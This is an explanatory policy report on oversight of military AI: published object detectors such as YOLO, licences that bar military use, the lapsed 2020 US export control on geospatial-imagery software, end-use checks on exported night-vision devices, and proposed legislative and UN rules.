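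*A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a scheme by the company OPAQUE that ties a model's weights to approved machines. The scheme's public demonstration used synthetic evidence instead of real chips. Even a perfect lock would only stop a copy from running on unapproved machines. It would not affect what an approved drone attacks, and a drone that works offline must carry whatever it needs to unlock the model.

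The ministry has the most influence over a model before releasing it. It could test each finished model on frames the company has never seen, including frames of civilians, and release only versions that pass. It could also number every copy and require the company to ask before retraining or reselling it. These duties would fit into the monitoring procedure each access agreement must already contain, but they would be hard to enforce after release. A company that passes on a copy of a model still has its own, so inspectors can't detect the transfer by counting, as they can when exported night-vision goggles go missing.

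## Published object detectors and the US export control on image-analysis software

Ukraine's defence ministry can test a detector before a company takes it away, but nobody has that chance with YOLO ("You Only Look Once"), a family of fast object detectors that anyone can download, retrain and put on a drone. YOLO's creator left computer vision research in 2020 because of its military uses. Some developers now publish models under licences that forbid such uses. For a few years, the US government also restricted exports of one kind of software for training detectors.

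### How YOLO finds objects in one pass

Joseph Redmon, then at the University of Washington, published the first version of YOLO with three colleagues in 2015. Leading detectors at the time picked out about 2,000 regions of an image that might contain an object, then examined each one. YOLO ran a single neural network once over the whole image.

The first version divided the image into 49 cells, seven across and seven down. For each cell the network predicted two boxes, each with four numbers for its position and size and one for confidence. It also gave a probability for each of 20 types of object, such as "car" or "person". The whole output was

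7 × 7 × (2 × 5 + 20) = 1,470 numbers.

A box's confidence times the probability of "car" gives its score as a car. Several boxes often land on the same car, so the software measures how far two boxes overlap:

overlap = area inside both boxes / area inside at least one.

If two boxes overlap heavily, the detector keeps only the one with the higher score. The first version often missed small objects close together, because each cell could name only one type of object. This is a serious weakness when detecting vehicles from the air, and later versions reduced it by examining the image at several scales.

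Detecting objects in a single pass needs little computing power. Suppose a small version of the detector has 3 million weights and needs 9 billion arithmetic operations per image. Its weights fill about 6 megabytes, and processing 30 images a second takes 270 billion operations a second. Computers smaller than a bank card can do trillions of operations a second, so a drone can carry the detector and keep using it when an enemy jams its radio link.

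Retraining a published network takes little work because it can already recognise edges, wheels and shadows from its training on everyday photographs. A developer only has to adjust it with labelled pictures of the new objects. Labelling 5,000 pictures with three vehicles each would take about 42 hours if drawing each box took ten seconds. One graphics card can often do the training in hours or days. Getting the pictures is much harder, which is why Ukraine's labelled frames are so valuable to other armies.

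### Redmon's exit

Redmon expected military use of his object detector, YOLO. The sarcastic ending of his paper on YOLOv3 named the military, after Google and Facebook, among those "heavily funding vision research". Import AI (2018), a newsletter on AI research, quoted the passage.

On 20 February 2020 Redmon wrote on Twitter that he had stopped doing computer vision research "because I saw the impact my work was having". He had loved the work, but military applications and privacy concerns "eventually became impossible to ignore". Synced's *YOLO Creator Joseph Redmon Stopped CV Research Due to Ethical Concerns* (2020) reports that the tweet was part of a discussion about NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, which had just asked authors to describe the broader impact of their work. Some colleagues sympathised, but others thought Redmon was just the kind of researcher who should stay in the field,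 according to The Decoder's *Well-known AI researcher quits*.

Other developers published a fourth version of YOLO within about two months. Import AI (2020) reported that Redmon, when asked for an opinion of it, replied "doesn't matter what I think!" By 2025 the series had reached YOLOv12, according to the encyclopedia article *You Only Look Once*.

Redmon's exit therefore took nothing away from any army, because YOLO's users already had the code and needed nothing more from him. He could withhold only his future work. Google's exit from Project Maven, by contrast, forced the Pentagon to find another supplier for its display. Redmon later returned to computer vision to work on models that environmental and humanitarian groups can use to analyse satellite images. *OlmoEarth* (Herzog, Bastani and colleagues, 2025), which lists him among its main authors, presents the models, and the research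 institute Ai2 publishes them.

### From research papers to surveillance patents

Redmon's concern about privacy is easier to study than his concern about armies, because companies that sell surveillance technology apply for patents, and patents cite research. For *The Surveillance AI Pipeline* (2023), Kalluri, Agnew and colleagues collected more than 19,000 papers published between 1990 and 2020 at the leading computer-vision conference, and more than 23,000 patents that cite them. They read 100 of the papers and 100 of the patents closely and sorted them by what each extracts data about.

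| Main target | Documents out of 200 |
|---|---|
| Human body parts, such as faces | 62 |
| Whole human bodies | 74 |
| Places where people live, work or travel | 34 |
| Other traces of people, such as their preferences | 6 |
| Unspecified "objects" or "images" | 22 |
| Only non-human things | 2 |

Kalluri and colleagues report that 90% of the papers and patents in their sample enable the extraction of data about humans, but their counts come to 88% (90% of the papers and 86% of the patents). The category is broad enough to include a method for dividing a photograph of an office into objects, because an office is a human space. The 68% that concern bodies or body parts are closer to what most people would call surveillance, but they may include harmless uses such as focusing a camera on a face.

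For the full collection, the researchers searched the patents for words that indicate surveillance. Among papers cited in any patent, the share cited in at least one surveillance patent rose from 50% in the 1990s to 79% in the 2010s. A later version of the study, published in Nature in 2025, also found that the number of papers cited in surveillance patents had grown fivefold between those decades.

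A word search cannot easily distinguish a surveillance system from an invention whose patent mentions surveillance in a long list of possible uses. A patent also does not prove that anyone used the invention, because it gives the owner a right to stop others from using it, and many owners never build what they patent. A citation may mean only that the applicant or the patent office considered a paper relevant. Counting patents can also miss military use, because an army that retrains YOLO on a classified network has no reason to patent the result.

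Kalluri and colleagues considered only uses that the papers and patents describe, so their study is better evidence of what inventors thought the research was good for. This matters because researchers sometimes say that nobody could have foreseen how others would use their work.

### Licences that forbid military use

The licence for Redmon's new models bars use by the military and by extractive industries such as mining, according to Guerrero of the software company Voxel51. Open Cosmos' *Data Product License Agreement* similarly forbids customers to use one of the company's satellite data products for military offensive operations, weapons targeting or targeting support.

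These clauses bind whoever accepts the licence. Ai2's *ImpACT License Low Risk*, written for other models, also requires users to pass its limits on to later users as enforceable terms. It also covers new models trained on the original model's output.

Usually only the developer can sue over a breach of the licence, because it owns the copyright and is a party to the licence. People injured with the software's help have neither basis for suing. The developer must first learn of the breach and then prove that a particular weapon contains its model.

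Suing an army is even harder. Foreign armies can often claim state immunity. In the US, copyright owners can claim money from the federal government but cannot get a court order to stop it from using their work. In *Bitmanagement Software v. United States*, a German company sued over the number of copies the US Navy had made of its software, which the Navy had put on hundreds of thousands of computers. The company won on appeal in 2021, and a court later set the damages at $154,400. There appears to be no public case in which a developer has enforced a ban on military use against an army.

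The best-known apparent breach involved a language model. In November 2024, Reuters reported that researchers linked to China's military had built a tool called ChatBIT on Meta's Llama, whose terms then barred military use. Meta called the use unauthorised but does not appear to have sued anyone. Within days, it opened Llama to US defence agencies and their contractors. Simmons-Edler and colleagues list ChatBIT among the military systems that developers have publicly demonstrated.

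A ban can still deter a large arms manufacturer, whose lawyers check licences and whose customers may ask about them. A militia or a secret army unit has much less reason to care. These clauses therefore work best on users who are already fairly likely to obey other rules.

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement*, want to give institutions such as universities a binding veto over transfers of research when there is a credible risk of military use. They argue that responsibility now spreads over so many people that nobody can stop a transfer. In their simple model, the share of responsibility that anyone can enforce is

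a^(n − 1) / n,

where n is the number of actors and a is the chance that each one coordinates with the others. With their standard values, six actors and a chance of 0.95, the share is 13%. With a veto, the model sets it at 100% by assumption, so it illustrates their argument but cannot test it. A veto would also have to come before publication to have much effect on something like YOLO.

### The US export control of 2020

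Export law can restrict software regardless of what its licence allows. On 6 January 2020 the US Commerce Department began requiring an export licence for certain software that learns to find objects in satellite and aerial images. Akin Gump's *BIS Publishes a Temporary Unilateral Control on a Type of Machine Learning* (2020) calls this the first dual-use export control to apply explicitly to a type of AI software.

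The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Software Specially Designed To Automate the Analysis of Geospatial Imagery* (2020) required a licence to export the covered software to any destination except Canada. Officials judged applications case by case. The only exception to the licence requirement was for the US government's own use. Companies also needed a licence to show the source code to most foreign employees inside the US.

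The rule covered only software specially designed to train a deep convolutional neural network to analyse geospatial images and point clouds (sets of measured points in space). Most detectors at the time used this type of network. To be covered, the software also had to meet all four criteria in the table. The second column compares an ordinary YOLO program against each one.

| Criterion | Ordinary YOLO training program |
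|---|---|
| Has a graphical interface in which users mark examples of an object and of other things | Usually not, since a separate program does this |
| Adjusts the size, colour and angle of the marked objects to make them more alike | Usually not |
| Trains a deep convolutional network on the examples | Yes, in most versions |
| Finds objects by matching their "rotational pattern" | No |

The second and fourth criteria address the problem that a truck seen from above can point in any direction. The controlled software rotated its example images so that the trucks all pointed the same way. Developers more often train the network on copies of each image rotated to many angles, so that it learns to recognize trucks at any angle.

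### What the definition left out

According to the law firm WSGR, the rule probably doesn't cover software that fails any of the four criteria, but it may cover separate pieces that together meet them all. A company could therefore avoid the rule by leaving out a feature that few customers would miss.

The rule also left out finished detectors, because it covered only software for training them. Akin Gump notes that it did not apply to services, so this rule would not have stopped a US company from using the controlled software at home and selling the resulting detections to a foreign army. Nor did it cover general-purpose models such as CLIP, which links pictures to text. *Self-Destructing Models* (2022) describes a demonstration that adapted CLIP to satellite images using only open-source tools. OlmoEarth would fall outside the rule too, because it uses a transformer, a newer type of network.

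The wording was too vague in other respects. The rule did not define "geospatial", and Akin Gump's lawyers wondered whether the term might cover sensors on cars, security cameras on buildings or a panoramic phone video. They also said that temporary controls like this one often begin when a company asks the government how to classify a product. The four criteria may therefore describe one program, which would explain why they fit so few others.

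The largest gap comes from a general exclusion in US export law. Under *§ 734.7 Published* in the eCFR, the export rules do not apply to most unclassified software that is available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Posting the software on a public website is enough. Even a YOLO program that met all four criteria would have been exempt once its developer put it online. The Linux Foundation's *The EAR and Open Source Software* adds that EU law has a similar exclusion.

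The exemption for published software may not cover models released under some restrictive licences. A clause against military use probably leaves the exemption intact, because it limits what people do with a model. But Ai2 also has stricter licences for riskier models, which do not let users pass the model on. A model released under one of these might not count as published. A cautious developer could then need an export licence when a developer who imposed no limits would not.

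### Why the control appears to have lapsed

The control was set to last one year, and the government could extend it for two more if it proposed the same control to the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of more than 40 states that coordinate their export rules. The US made the proposal, but because of the pandemic the group did not formally meet in 2020 and had too little time to discuss the proposal in 2021. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Control Classification Number 0Y521 Series Supplement* (2022) extended the control for the last time, to 6 January 2023. Any further extension needed a published decision by a senior official that it was in the national interest.

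The official table of temporary controls shows no such decision. In June 2026 it still gave January 2023 as the end date, according to CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 774*. The table keeps expired entries, such as an epoxy resin with an end date in 2016, so the software's presence there does not mean that the control is still in force. Unless the government moved it to another list, the software now belongs to the residual class of goods, which usually need a licence only for embargoed countries and certain users or purposes.

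### Later controls on models and data

The US has since tried to control models themselves. According to *Sovereign by necessity* (2026), a January 2025 rule was the first to put the weights of the most advanced closed models under export control, but the government later rescinded it. In 2026 a government letter required a licence before any foreign person anywhere could receive Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Naming products avoids having to define a technology, but it works only while the developer controls access to the model, and no one controls access to YOLO.

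*Mind the Gap* (2024) argues that controls should focus instead on training data, because AI systems differ from ordinary computing in what they learn, and a government could not restrict their software or hardware without also restricting ordinary computing. This is a good argument for military detectors, because labelled pictures of an enemy's vehicles are scarcer than the software. The 2020 rule did not cover such pictures, and the limits on US satellite images during the Iran war were a separate measure. But data controls do little once someone has a trained model, and they cannot restrict the many pictures of tanks already online.

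China's draft export controls on AI technologies, proposed in October 2026, also exempt technology that is already public, so neither country's controls would cover published detectors.

### What open publication makes possible

Open publication makes some oversight easier. Because published detectors can be downloaded, Liezenga and colleagues could measure how badly they perform on military video, a test no outsider can run on Maven. Outsiders can learn less from a published detector about a copy that an army has retrained in secret, but an auditor with access to that copy could compare it with the original.

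Many humanitarian users could not build such tools themselves. Researchers have adapted YOLO models to find landmines. OlmoEarth's partners use it to protect mangroves and monitor food security, and Ai2's *The OlmoEarth Platform* (2026) also lists work on deforestation and wildfire risk. Herzog and colleagues compared OlmoEarth with 12 other models and found that, after full retraining, it did best on 19 of 29 tasks. A small Ukrainian company building interceptors against attack drones can also start from a published detector, and so can a militia. Large armies could develop their own detectors, so publication makes the most difference to users with little money, whatever their purpose.

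Stricter rules would also have drawbacks. Simmons-Edler and colleagues point out that the gap between civilian and military AI is unusually small, and they fear that governments will respond with bans on publication and limits on researchers' travel. Such measures would hamper civilian research and come too late for detectors already on thousands of computers.

Developers can still choose what to publish. OlmoEarth's training images have pixels 10 metres wide, larger than a tank, so they might show a new airstrip but not a tank parked beside it. The team also tried images with 2.5-metre pixels and found no significant improvement on its tests, so its intended users lose little from the coarser images. The coarse resolution limits targeting more reliably than a licence clause does, because a user who ignored the licence would still have to retrain the model on sharper images, and YOLO would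 be just as good a starting point for that. Publishing a detector already trained on armoured vehicles would give that user the part that is hardest to get.

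## End-use checks on exported night-vision devices

US officials regularly visit foreign armies' storerooms to count exported night-vision goggles, which let soldiers see people and vehicles in the dark. Nobody can count the copies of a published AI detector. The goggles need no AI, but their inspection record shows how much a government can learn about sensing equipment after exporting it.

### Promises, inventories and storage checks

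In 1996 Congress required a programme to monitor how foreign recipients use American arms. The programme must provide reasonable assurance, "to the extent practicable", that recipients use the arms for the purposes for which the US supplied them. The Pentagon responded with Golden Sentry, which covers equipment that the US government transfers to other governments. The State Department runs a separate programme for arms that companies sell directly.

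Before delivery, recipients promise to use the equipment only for its intended purpose and not to pass it on without written US consent. They also promise to guard it about as well as the US would and to let US officials observe it and ask about its use. A government that substantially breaks these promises can lose future deliveries.

Staff at US embassies carry out the checks. For most equipment, they only have to observe one item or group of items in each country every quarter. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, gives examples in *Northern Triangle* (2022). Staff completed one check by looking at a social media post about a US-supplied plane carrying COVID-19 vaccines, and another by watching five helicopters fly at an Independence Day celebration.

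Stricter rules apply to 19 types of sensitive items, including certain missiles and night-vision devices, according to GAO's *Excess Defense Articles* (2025). In peacetime, staff must check each item's serial number within 90 days of its arrival. Every year after that, they must see every item again and assess the security of the recipient's storage site.

### Overdue inventories in Ukraine

The US suspended these checks in Ukraine in February 2022, just before thousands of sensitive items began to arrive. According to the DoD Inspector General's *Evaluation of the DoD's Enhanced End-Use Monitoring of Defense Articles* (2024), Ukraine had received sensitive equipment worth $1.699 billion by 2 June 2023. Inventories were overdue for $1.005 billion of it, or 59%. Army Times (2024) reported that most of the improperly tracked items were night-vision devices.

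The inspector general found several reasons. The Pentagon had no procedure for such checks in a war zone until December 2022. The responsible embassy office had too few people at the transit hubs outside Ukraine, and its staff could not travel freely inside the country. Ukrainian forces had ten barcode scanners, none of them at the front, where much of the equipment went within days of arriving. Some of the errors were clerical. Staff overlooked an email with the serial numbers of Stinger missile launchers for 14 months, and the database listed inspection dates in 1970 or 2043 for some items.

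The database marks an item as overdue if nobody has recorded an inventory within 90 days of its entry, or within a year of the last inventory, so overdue status is not evidence of diversion. The item may be on a soldier's helmet, in a burnt-out vehicle, in a storeroom that no inspector has visited, or on the black market. Thousands of the overdue items were missiles that Ukraine had already fired but had reported without serial numbers. The inspector general did not examine whether anyone had diverted equipment, but warned that poor records may increase the risk of theft.

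Records of reusable equipment were also poor, so fired missiles do not explain all the gaps. In a sample from the early deliveries, staff had counted none of 68 Stinger launchers and only eight of 61 Javelin launch units, whose sights also work at night. Ukraine also reported losses late. Five reports from the winter of 2022–23 covered 44 lost or destroyed night-vision devices, and the reports arrived an average of about 246 days after the loss. If Russian troops had picked up a working device, they could have studied it for about eight months before the US learned that it was missing.

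The Pentagon's policy office objected that nobody can keep a perfect, up-to-date inventory in a war, and said the US could still reasonably conclude that Ukraine was complying with its obligations. The office is surely right about wartime inventories, but its conclusion about compliance relies on other evidence, since the inventories could not support it.

The records then improved a great deal, as the DoD Inspector General's *Follow-up Evaluation of Enhanced End-Use Monitoring of Defense Articles Provided to Ukraine* (2024) shows.

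| | June 2023 | May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Value of sensitive equipment supplied | $1.70 billion | $2.61 billion |
| Share of items overdue | 60% | 12% |
| Value of overdue items | $1.0 billion | $0.2 billion |
| Overdue share by value | 59% | About 8% |

Most of the improvement came from quarterly reports in which Ukraine listed what it still had and what it had lost or fired. US staff then took the lost and fired items off the overdue list, so the figures improved partly because staff learned that equipment was gone. Ukraine also mistakenly listed 421 items as lost, destroyed or fired and later reported that it still had them.

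Self-reporting gives weaker assurance than a visit because the recipient supplies the evidence about its own conduct. But Ukraine depended on further deliveries, so it had good reason to keep its records in order. The largest remaining gap was in equipment that other countries had passed on to Ukraine with US consent, 30% of which had no inventory data.

### The 2025 audit in Israel

Monitoring also declined in Israel after the Gaza war began. In November 2024 the Pentagon had records for only 44% of the items under the stricter rules, down from 69% before the war (Noury, 2025). The published version of the DoD Inspector General's *Audit of DoD's Enhanced End-Use Monitoring in Israel* (2025), released on 17 December 2025, does not identify these items, so outsiders cannot tell how many were night-vision devices.

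The Jerusalem Post reported that travel restrictions and staff shortages had stopped many inspections, and that neither Central Command nor the Pentagon agency that runs Golden Sentry noticed the growing gaps. According to the audit, incomplete monitoring does not imply misuse by Israel. Central Command agreed to an inspection of the responsible embassy office, in person or remotely, in the 2026 financial year.

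### Checking custody and checking use

Even a complete inventory would not show how soldiers use their goggles. A unit could use the same pairs to patrol a border and to raid a newspaper, and every serial number would still match at the annual check.

Pentagon officials told GAO in 2022 that the Golden Sentry programme is designed to verify that recipients still have the equipment and guard it properly, not how they use it. However, the programme's guidance includes preventing misuse among its aims. In a letter to GAO, the Pentagon said its inspectors are unlikely to see misuse because they do not watch operations. It expects to learn of misuse from third parties, and it relies on recipients' promises and their wish for future deliveries.

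This design makes sense if the main danger is that an enemy captures or buys the devices and American troops lose their advantage at night. It does little to protect people whom the recipient itself may mistreat.

GAO's best-documented case concerns 220 Jeeps that the US had given Guatemala for task forces against drug trafficking. On 31 August 2018 President Jimmy Morales announced the end of a UN-backed anti-corruption commission that was reportedly investigating his campaign finances. That day, seven of the Jeeps, with mounted weapons, circled the US embassy and later parked outside the commission's headquarters. Guatemala said they were there to protect justice and security bodies. The Pentagon ended its support for the task forces in February 2019 and withheld 38 more Jeeps, but had no authority to take back those already delivered.

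The Golden Sentry programme did not cover the Jeeps because the US had supplied them under a different law. Officials said they would have responded the same way if it had. The unit involved also had US-supplied night-vision devices, but the Pentagon did not increase its monitoring of the task forces' other equipment. Misuse of night-vision goggles would be much harder for an outsider to notice than armed Jeeps outside an office.

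GAO also found that custody checks could fail in peacetime. The Pentagon's records for Honduras listed 70 night-vision devices under the stricter rules. Staff had probably done none of the required checks between April and September 2021, because they mistakenly believed that the stricter rules did not apply. One spreadsheet nevertheless listed every required check in that period as completed.

Third-party reports can make up for this only if someone follows them up. GAO's *U.S. Arms Transfers* (2025) examined a Pentagon list of 158 possible violations worldwide. Only twelve came from news or social media, although the Pentagon relies on such sources to learn of misuse. The State Department, which investigates such cases, had reported three violations to Congress since 2019 and could not show that it had assessed most of the others against the legal criteria for reporting.

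During an inventory in one country, staff discovered that night-vision devices were missing. But a Pentagon official told GAO that staff might not report poorly secured devices for fear of harming relations with the host country. In another case, the State Department found that a recipient's use of an aircraft was not a violation because the agreement had not clearly defined the limits on the aircraft's use.

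In 2022 GAO recommended that the Pentagon evaluate whether its Golden Sentry programme gives reasonable assurance of proper use. The Pentagon agreed, but in December 2025 it was still preparing a study with the State Department, and GAO lists the recommendation as open. By June 2026 the Pentagon had carried out two other recommendations, on the accuracy of its records and on who investigates misuse of equipment outside the programme.

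### What carries over to software

Serial numbers are useful for tracking goggles because making another pair requires a factory. A copy of detection software would carry the same number as the original, so an inspector who finds 50 numbered copies on 50 approved computers cannot tell whether a 51st exists elsewhere.

Software also changes after delivery. An inspector can check which version a computer holds by calculating the model file's hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters even one weight. If the hash matches the approved version's, the file is the approved one, but a mismatch may mean either a routine update or retraining on a new kind of target. The detection threshold is often in a separate settings file, which the inspector would also have to check. If the supplier issued monthly updates, an annual inspection would cover one version in twelve.

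| What an inspector wants to know | Night-vision device | Detection software |
|---|---|---|
| How many exist | Serial numbers | Accounts on the supplier's server, but no count of offline copies |
| Whether anyone has altered it | Seals and physical inspection | Hashes of the model and its settings |
| Whether it is secure | Locks and guards | Passwords, access rights and network connections |
| How the recipient used it | Usually no record | Logs, if the developer built them in and the inspector may read them |

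Software has an advantage in the last row because a detector can log every search and what the user did with the result, while ordinary goggles do not record what the wearer looked at. But the user may be the only one who checks these logs, as seems to have happened with Ukraine's vetted access to Clearview.

### Logs as a condition of export

Responsible Statecraft's *Who is responsible when an AI weapon pulls the trigger?* calls for export controls on AI targeting systems "with genuine end-use monitoring". It also calls for information about the algorithms to be disclosed for reviews after strikes, and for independent investigators with binding powers of access, as in aviation. Sahoo (2026), in *The Controllability Trap*, proposes that procurement agencies verify safeguards before acquiring military AI agents, and that investigators use the agents' logs to reconstruct serious failures of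 control.

An exporting government could license a sale only if the software logs its use, the recipient keeps the logs for an agreed period and a named inspector may read them. Recipients of US government transfers already promise to provide information about how they use the equipment, and a log would make that promise much easier to check.

The volume of data is a smaller obstacle than it seems, because an inspector can take a random sample. If a share m of all uses breaks the terms, the chance that a sample of n entries includes at least one breach is

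1 − (1 − m)^n.

A random sample of 300 log entries has a 95% chance of including at least one breach if one use in 100 is a breach, and a 26% chance if one in 1,000 is. At two minutes per entry, checking the sample takes ten hours, whether the log has ten thousand entries or a million. These figures hold only if the log is complete and the inspector can recognise a breach. For example, an entry may show that an officer approved a strike on a truck, but not who was inside.

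Secrecy is a more serious objection. Logs that show how precise a system is also reveal where an army is looking, what it fails to see and whom it plans to attack. Even an army that obeys every rule would hesitate to show them to a foreign government, and it might buy from a country that did not ask for them. Responsible Statecraft is therefore too optimistic in arguing that states would welcome monitoring if their systems were as precise as the makers claim.

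One compromise would leave the logs with the recipient. Each entry would include the hash of the previous one, so changing an old entry would break the chain. The recipient would send the exporting government only the latest hash each week. The hash would reveal nothing about operations but would prevent the recipient from secretly rewriting the log later. Inspectors would read the relevant entries only after a credible report of harm. This system would protect existing entries, but it could not show that a unit had used another copy of the software with logging switched off. Attack drones would also have to transmit their logs before impact.

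The inspector's independence matters as much as the technology. GAO examined 12 possible violations in detail and found that US officials had approved at least $46 billion in new arms sales to the countries involved while the cases were under investigation. A government that wants to sell weapons and keep an ally has little incentive to search that ally's logs thoroughly. The agreement would also have to state which uses it forbids. Otherwise, even a perfect log might lead to the same result as in the aircraft case.

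A logging condition would work best for large platforms that run on a few servers and need regular updates, because the exporter could withhold the next update if the recipient refused an inspection. The US had no comparable leverage over the Jeeps in Guatemala. The condition would be much weaker for a small detector that runs offline, and it would not apply to published models, which US export controls mostly exempt.

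## Rules for outside scrutiny: weapons reviews, legislatures and the United Nations

The US can ask to inspect the equipment it exports, but no foreign government inspects the software that US forces themselves use. Outside scrutiny of an army has to come from international law, its own country's legislature or promises it has made. Few existing rules clearly cover software that only senses or recommends, and most leave the army in control of the results.

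### What existing rules cover

| Rule | Covers software that only senses or recommends? | Who sees the result | What follows from a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 36 weapons review | Only if the state counts it as a means or method of warfare | The state's own reviewers | The state is responsible, but no body enforces the duty |
| Pentagon Directive 3000.09 | No | Pentagon officials, with some reports to Congress | Internal measures |
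| EU AI Act | Not if its use is exclusively military | Nobody, under the Act | Nothing, under the Act |
| Voluntary declarations | Often, in general terms | Whoever the state decides to tell | Criticism |

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, obliges states to determine whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would break international law in some or all circumstances. A program that ranks buildings may count as one of these, but each state decides that for itself. States need not publish their reviews, and according to *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (Malik, Nayak and colleagues, 2026), none has disclosed one for an AI-driven cyber tool.

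The US and Israel never joined the protocol, although the US reviews weapons under its own policy. Assaad and Dorsey argue that customary law requires such states to review weapons anyway. They concede that Lavender, the Israeli system that scores people in Gaza, could in principle pass a review, because the problem lies less in its design than in how the army used it. The Maven Smart System might similarly pass, because an outdated entry in a military database is not a property of the software. A single review is also of little use for a model that developers keep retraining, so Assaad and Dorsey suggest that states may have to repeat it.

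The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, last revised in 2023, requires that people can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over them. Senior officials must approve most such weapons before development and again before use. Maven falls outside these reviews because a person approves each strike. A 2024 law requires yearly reports to Congress on the autonomous weapons the Pentagon approves, but these reports don't cover decision-support systems like Maven either. The Pentagon enforces the directive on itself and can waive the reviews in urgent cases.

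The EU's AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever supplies them. For example, the Act bans building face databases by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet, as Clearview did, but an EU army could have such a database built for its exclusive use without breaking the Act. The Act does apply once the software is used for civilian work, such as when a police force adopts a military detector, and the supplier may then have to report serious incidents to a regulator.

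Voluntary declarations cover more kinds of software, but states commit to less under them. Dozens of states have endorsed the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the US launched in 2023 and which covers decision support. They promise legal reviews, training against automation bias, and systems that their own defence staff can audit. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) criticises such texts for vague language about "responsibility" that can obscure duties states already have. The criticism seems fair, since less than two years after launching the declaration, the US began to lose most of the staff who checked its targets for risks to civilians.

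### The United Nations and the dispute over binding rules

In December 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on military AI, which the Netherlands and South Korea sponsored. A later resolution convened informal exchanges in Geneva in June 2026, open to states and outside groups. These meetings could set an agenda but not adopt rules.

States disagree more openly in the older UN talks on autonomous weapons. More than 100 states, including Austria, Mexico and Pakistan, have called for a binding treaty. The US, Russia, India and Israel have resisted one, mostly arguing that existing law is enough. Such a treaty would probably not cover Maven, because it would concern weapons that select and attack targets without a person's decision.

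The Netherlands and South Korea have mainly pursued non-binding texts on military AI, through a series of summits that began in 2023. Even these texts are losing support. At the February 2026 summit in Spain, only 35 of 85 states signed the declaration, and the US and China did not.

Civil society groups want much more. Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots, a campaign of more than 300 organisations, call for an immediate moratorium on using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions. The moratorium would last until states ensure, among other things, that people can keep up with the systems' speed and scale and that investigators can trace the systems' outputs. The groups also want armies to immediately disclose how they use AI in attacks.

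A moratorium would have kept Maven from recommending the school in Minab, but the false entry would have stayed in the target database, where officers could have found it without AI. Depending on its wording, a moratorium might also ban useful checks, such as software that compares old and new satellite images of a target.

### Congress in 2026

At a congressional hearing on 16 September, Oliverio reported warnings that human approval may not ensure control. The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, which held the hearing, has no power to pass bills. The witness list in its *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) names five people, from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, two research institutes and a university, but nobody from the Pentagon or a supplier.

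Legislators who question the Pentagon directly have learned little. *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) sets out questions about AI in targeting, but the Pentagon can delay its answers, and members of the minority party cannot normally issue a subpoena on their own. In May, Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, complained that "eighty days on, we have not taken responsibility for that attack", Common Dreams reported.

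Several senators therefore proposed new duties. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) compares six bills from May and June. The table lists provisions that might apply to an outdated target record like the one for Minab.

| Sponsor | Provision | Effect on an outdated record |
|---|---|---|
| Slotkin | Waivers for autonomous weapons only if they err no more often than trained people | None, since people using the same record would make the same mistake |
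| Gillibrand | Extra human review of uncertain or anomalous outputs | Could catch it before a strike, if old imagery counts as an anomaly |
| Schiff | Tests with a realistic civilian presence, and a named commander for each engagement or class of engagements | Tests help only if they include outdated records |
| Coons and Reed | Sorting of systems by how much human judgement they need | Could lead to more careful checks of targets |
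| Kelly | Retention of records on targeting decisions | Helps investigators afterwards |
| Kelly and Cotton | Study of how AI affects the skills of military staff | None directly |

Some of these ideas entered Congress's annual defence bill. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, reported in June that Senator Kelly had added a provision on human authority over lethal force. The Senate version covered AI used in targeting as well as autonomous weapons. Commanders would have to be able to "supervise, intervene in, or terminate" a system's use of force, and staff would learn how to question its outputs. The Pentagon would test systems in realistic conditions and keep a repository of failures.

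The Senate version would ban certain uses of AI to monitor people in the US, with no waiver. This would put into law part of what Anthropic had tried to secure by contract. Its effect would depend on whether the ban covered data that agencies buy.

The House version was less detailed, but one section would close the gap in the Pentagon's directive by extending the policy to AI systems that "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions on the use of force. The section would also require these systems to be auditable and traceable.

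Just Security finds important omissions in the Senate bills. None systematically requires the military to assess risks to civilians before deploying an AI system, or deals with investigations after a strike to which AI contributed. The bills also do little about the pace of AI-assisted campaigns or exports of military AI.

By mid-October the full House had passed its version, but the Senate's had only cleared committee (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act*). The House Armed Services Committee released a final text on 8 December (Marcia Smith, 2026, *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA*). Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) describes versions from both chambers that day. The bill still needed final votes and the president's signature, so none of these provisions was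 yet law. Negotiators can also drop or rewrite what either chamber proposed in the summer.

### Notifying a legislature within 72 hours

Malik and colleagues designed their reporting rule for autonomous cyber weapons. It would apply when a government authorises an offensive system that can act without a person approving each attack and that might affect civilian infrastructure. The government would have 72 hours to notify a committee of legislators with access to classified information. The notice would confirm that the government had established who deployed and commanded the system, and had assessed whether the expected harm was proportionate. It would describe the scope of the targets and the foreseeable side effects, but leave out the underlying evidence.

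The committee could then question the reviewers in closed session and publish a redacted summary. This matters because one official can easily write a false notice, but several would struggle to keep a false story consistent under questioning. Malik and colleagues acknowledge they know of no direct test of this idea in secret oversight.

Most legislatures could not lawfully receive such a notice today. Malik and colleagues compared oversight bodies in six democracies and found that only the US congressional intelligence committees might be able to, and only for covert action. Australian law bars its committee from examining particular operations. The British committee can examine an operation only if the prime minister agrees that it is over. French law withholds information about current operations and the instructions behind them, the German committee has no authority over the armed forces'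 cyber units, and the Indian committee has no right to secret briefings. Malik and colleagues think legislators gained access to secrets partly by agreeing not to second-guess operations in progress.

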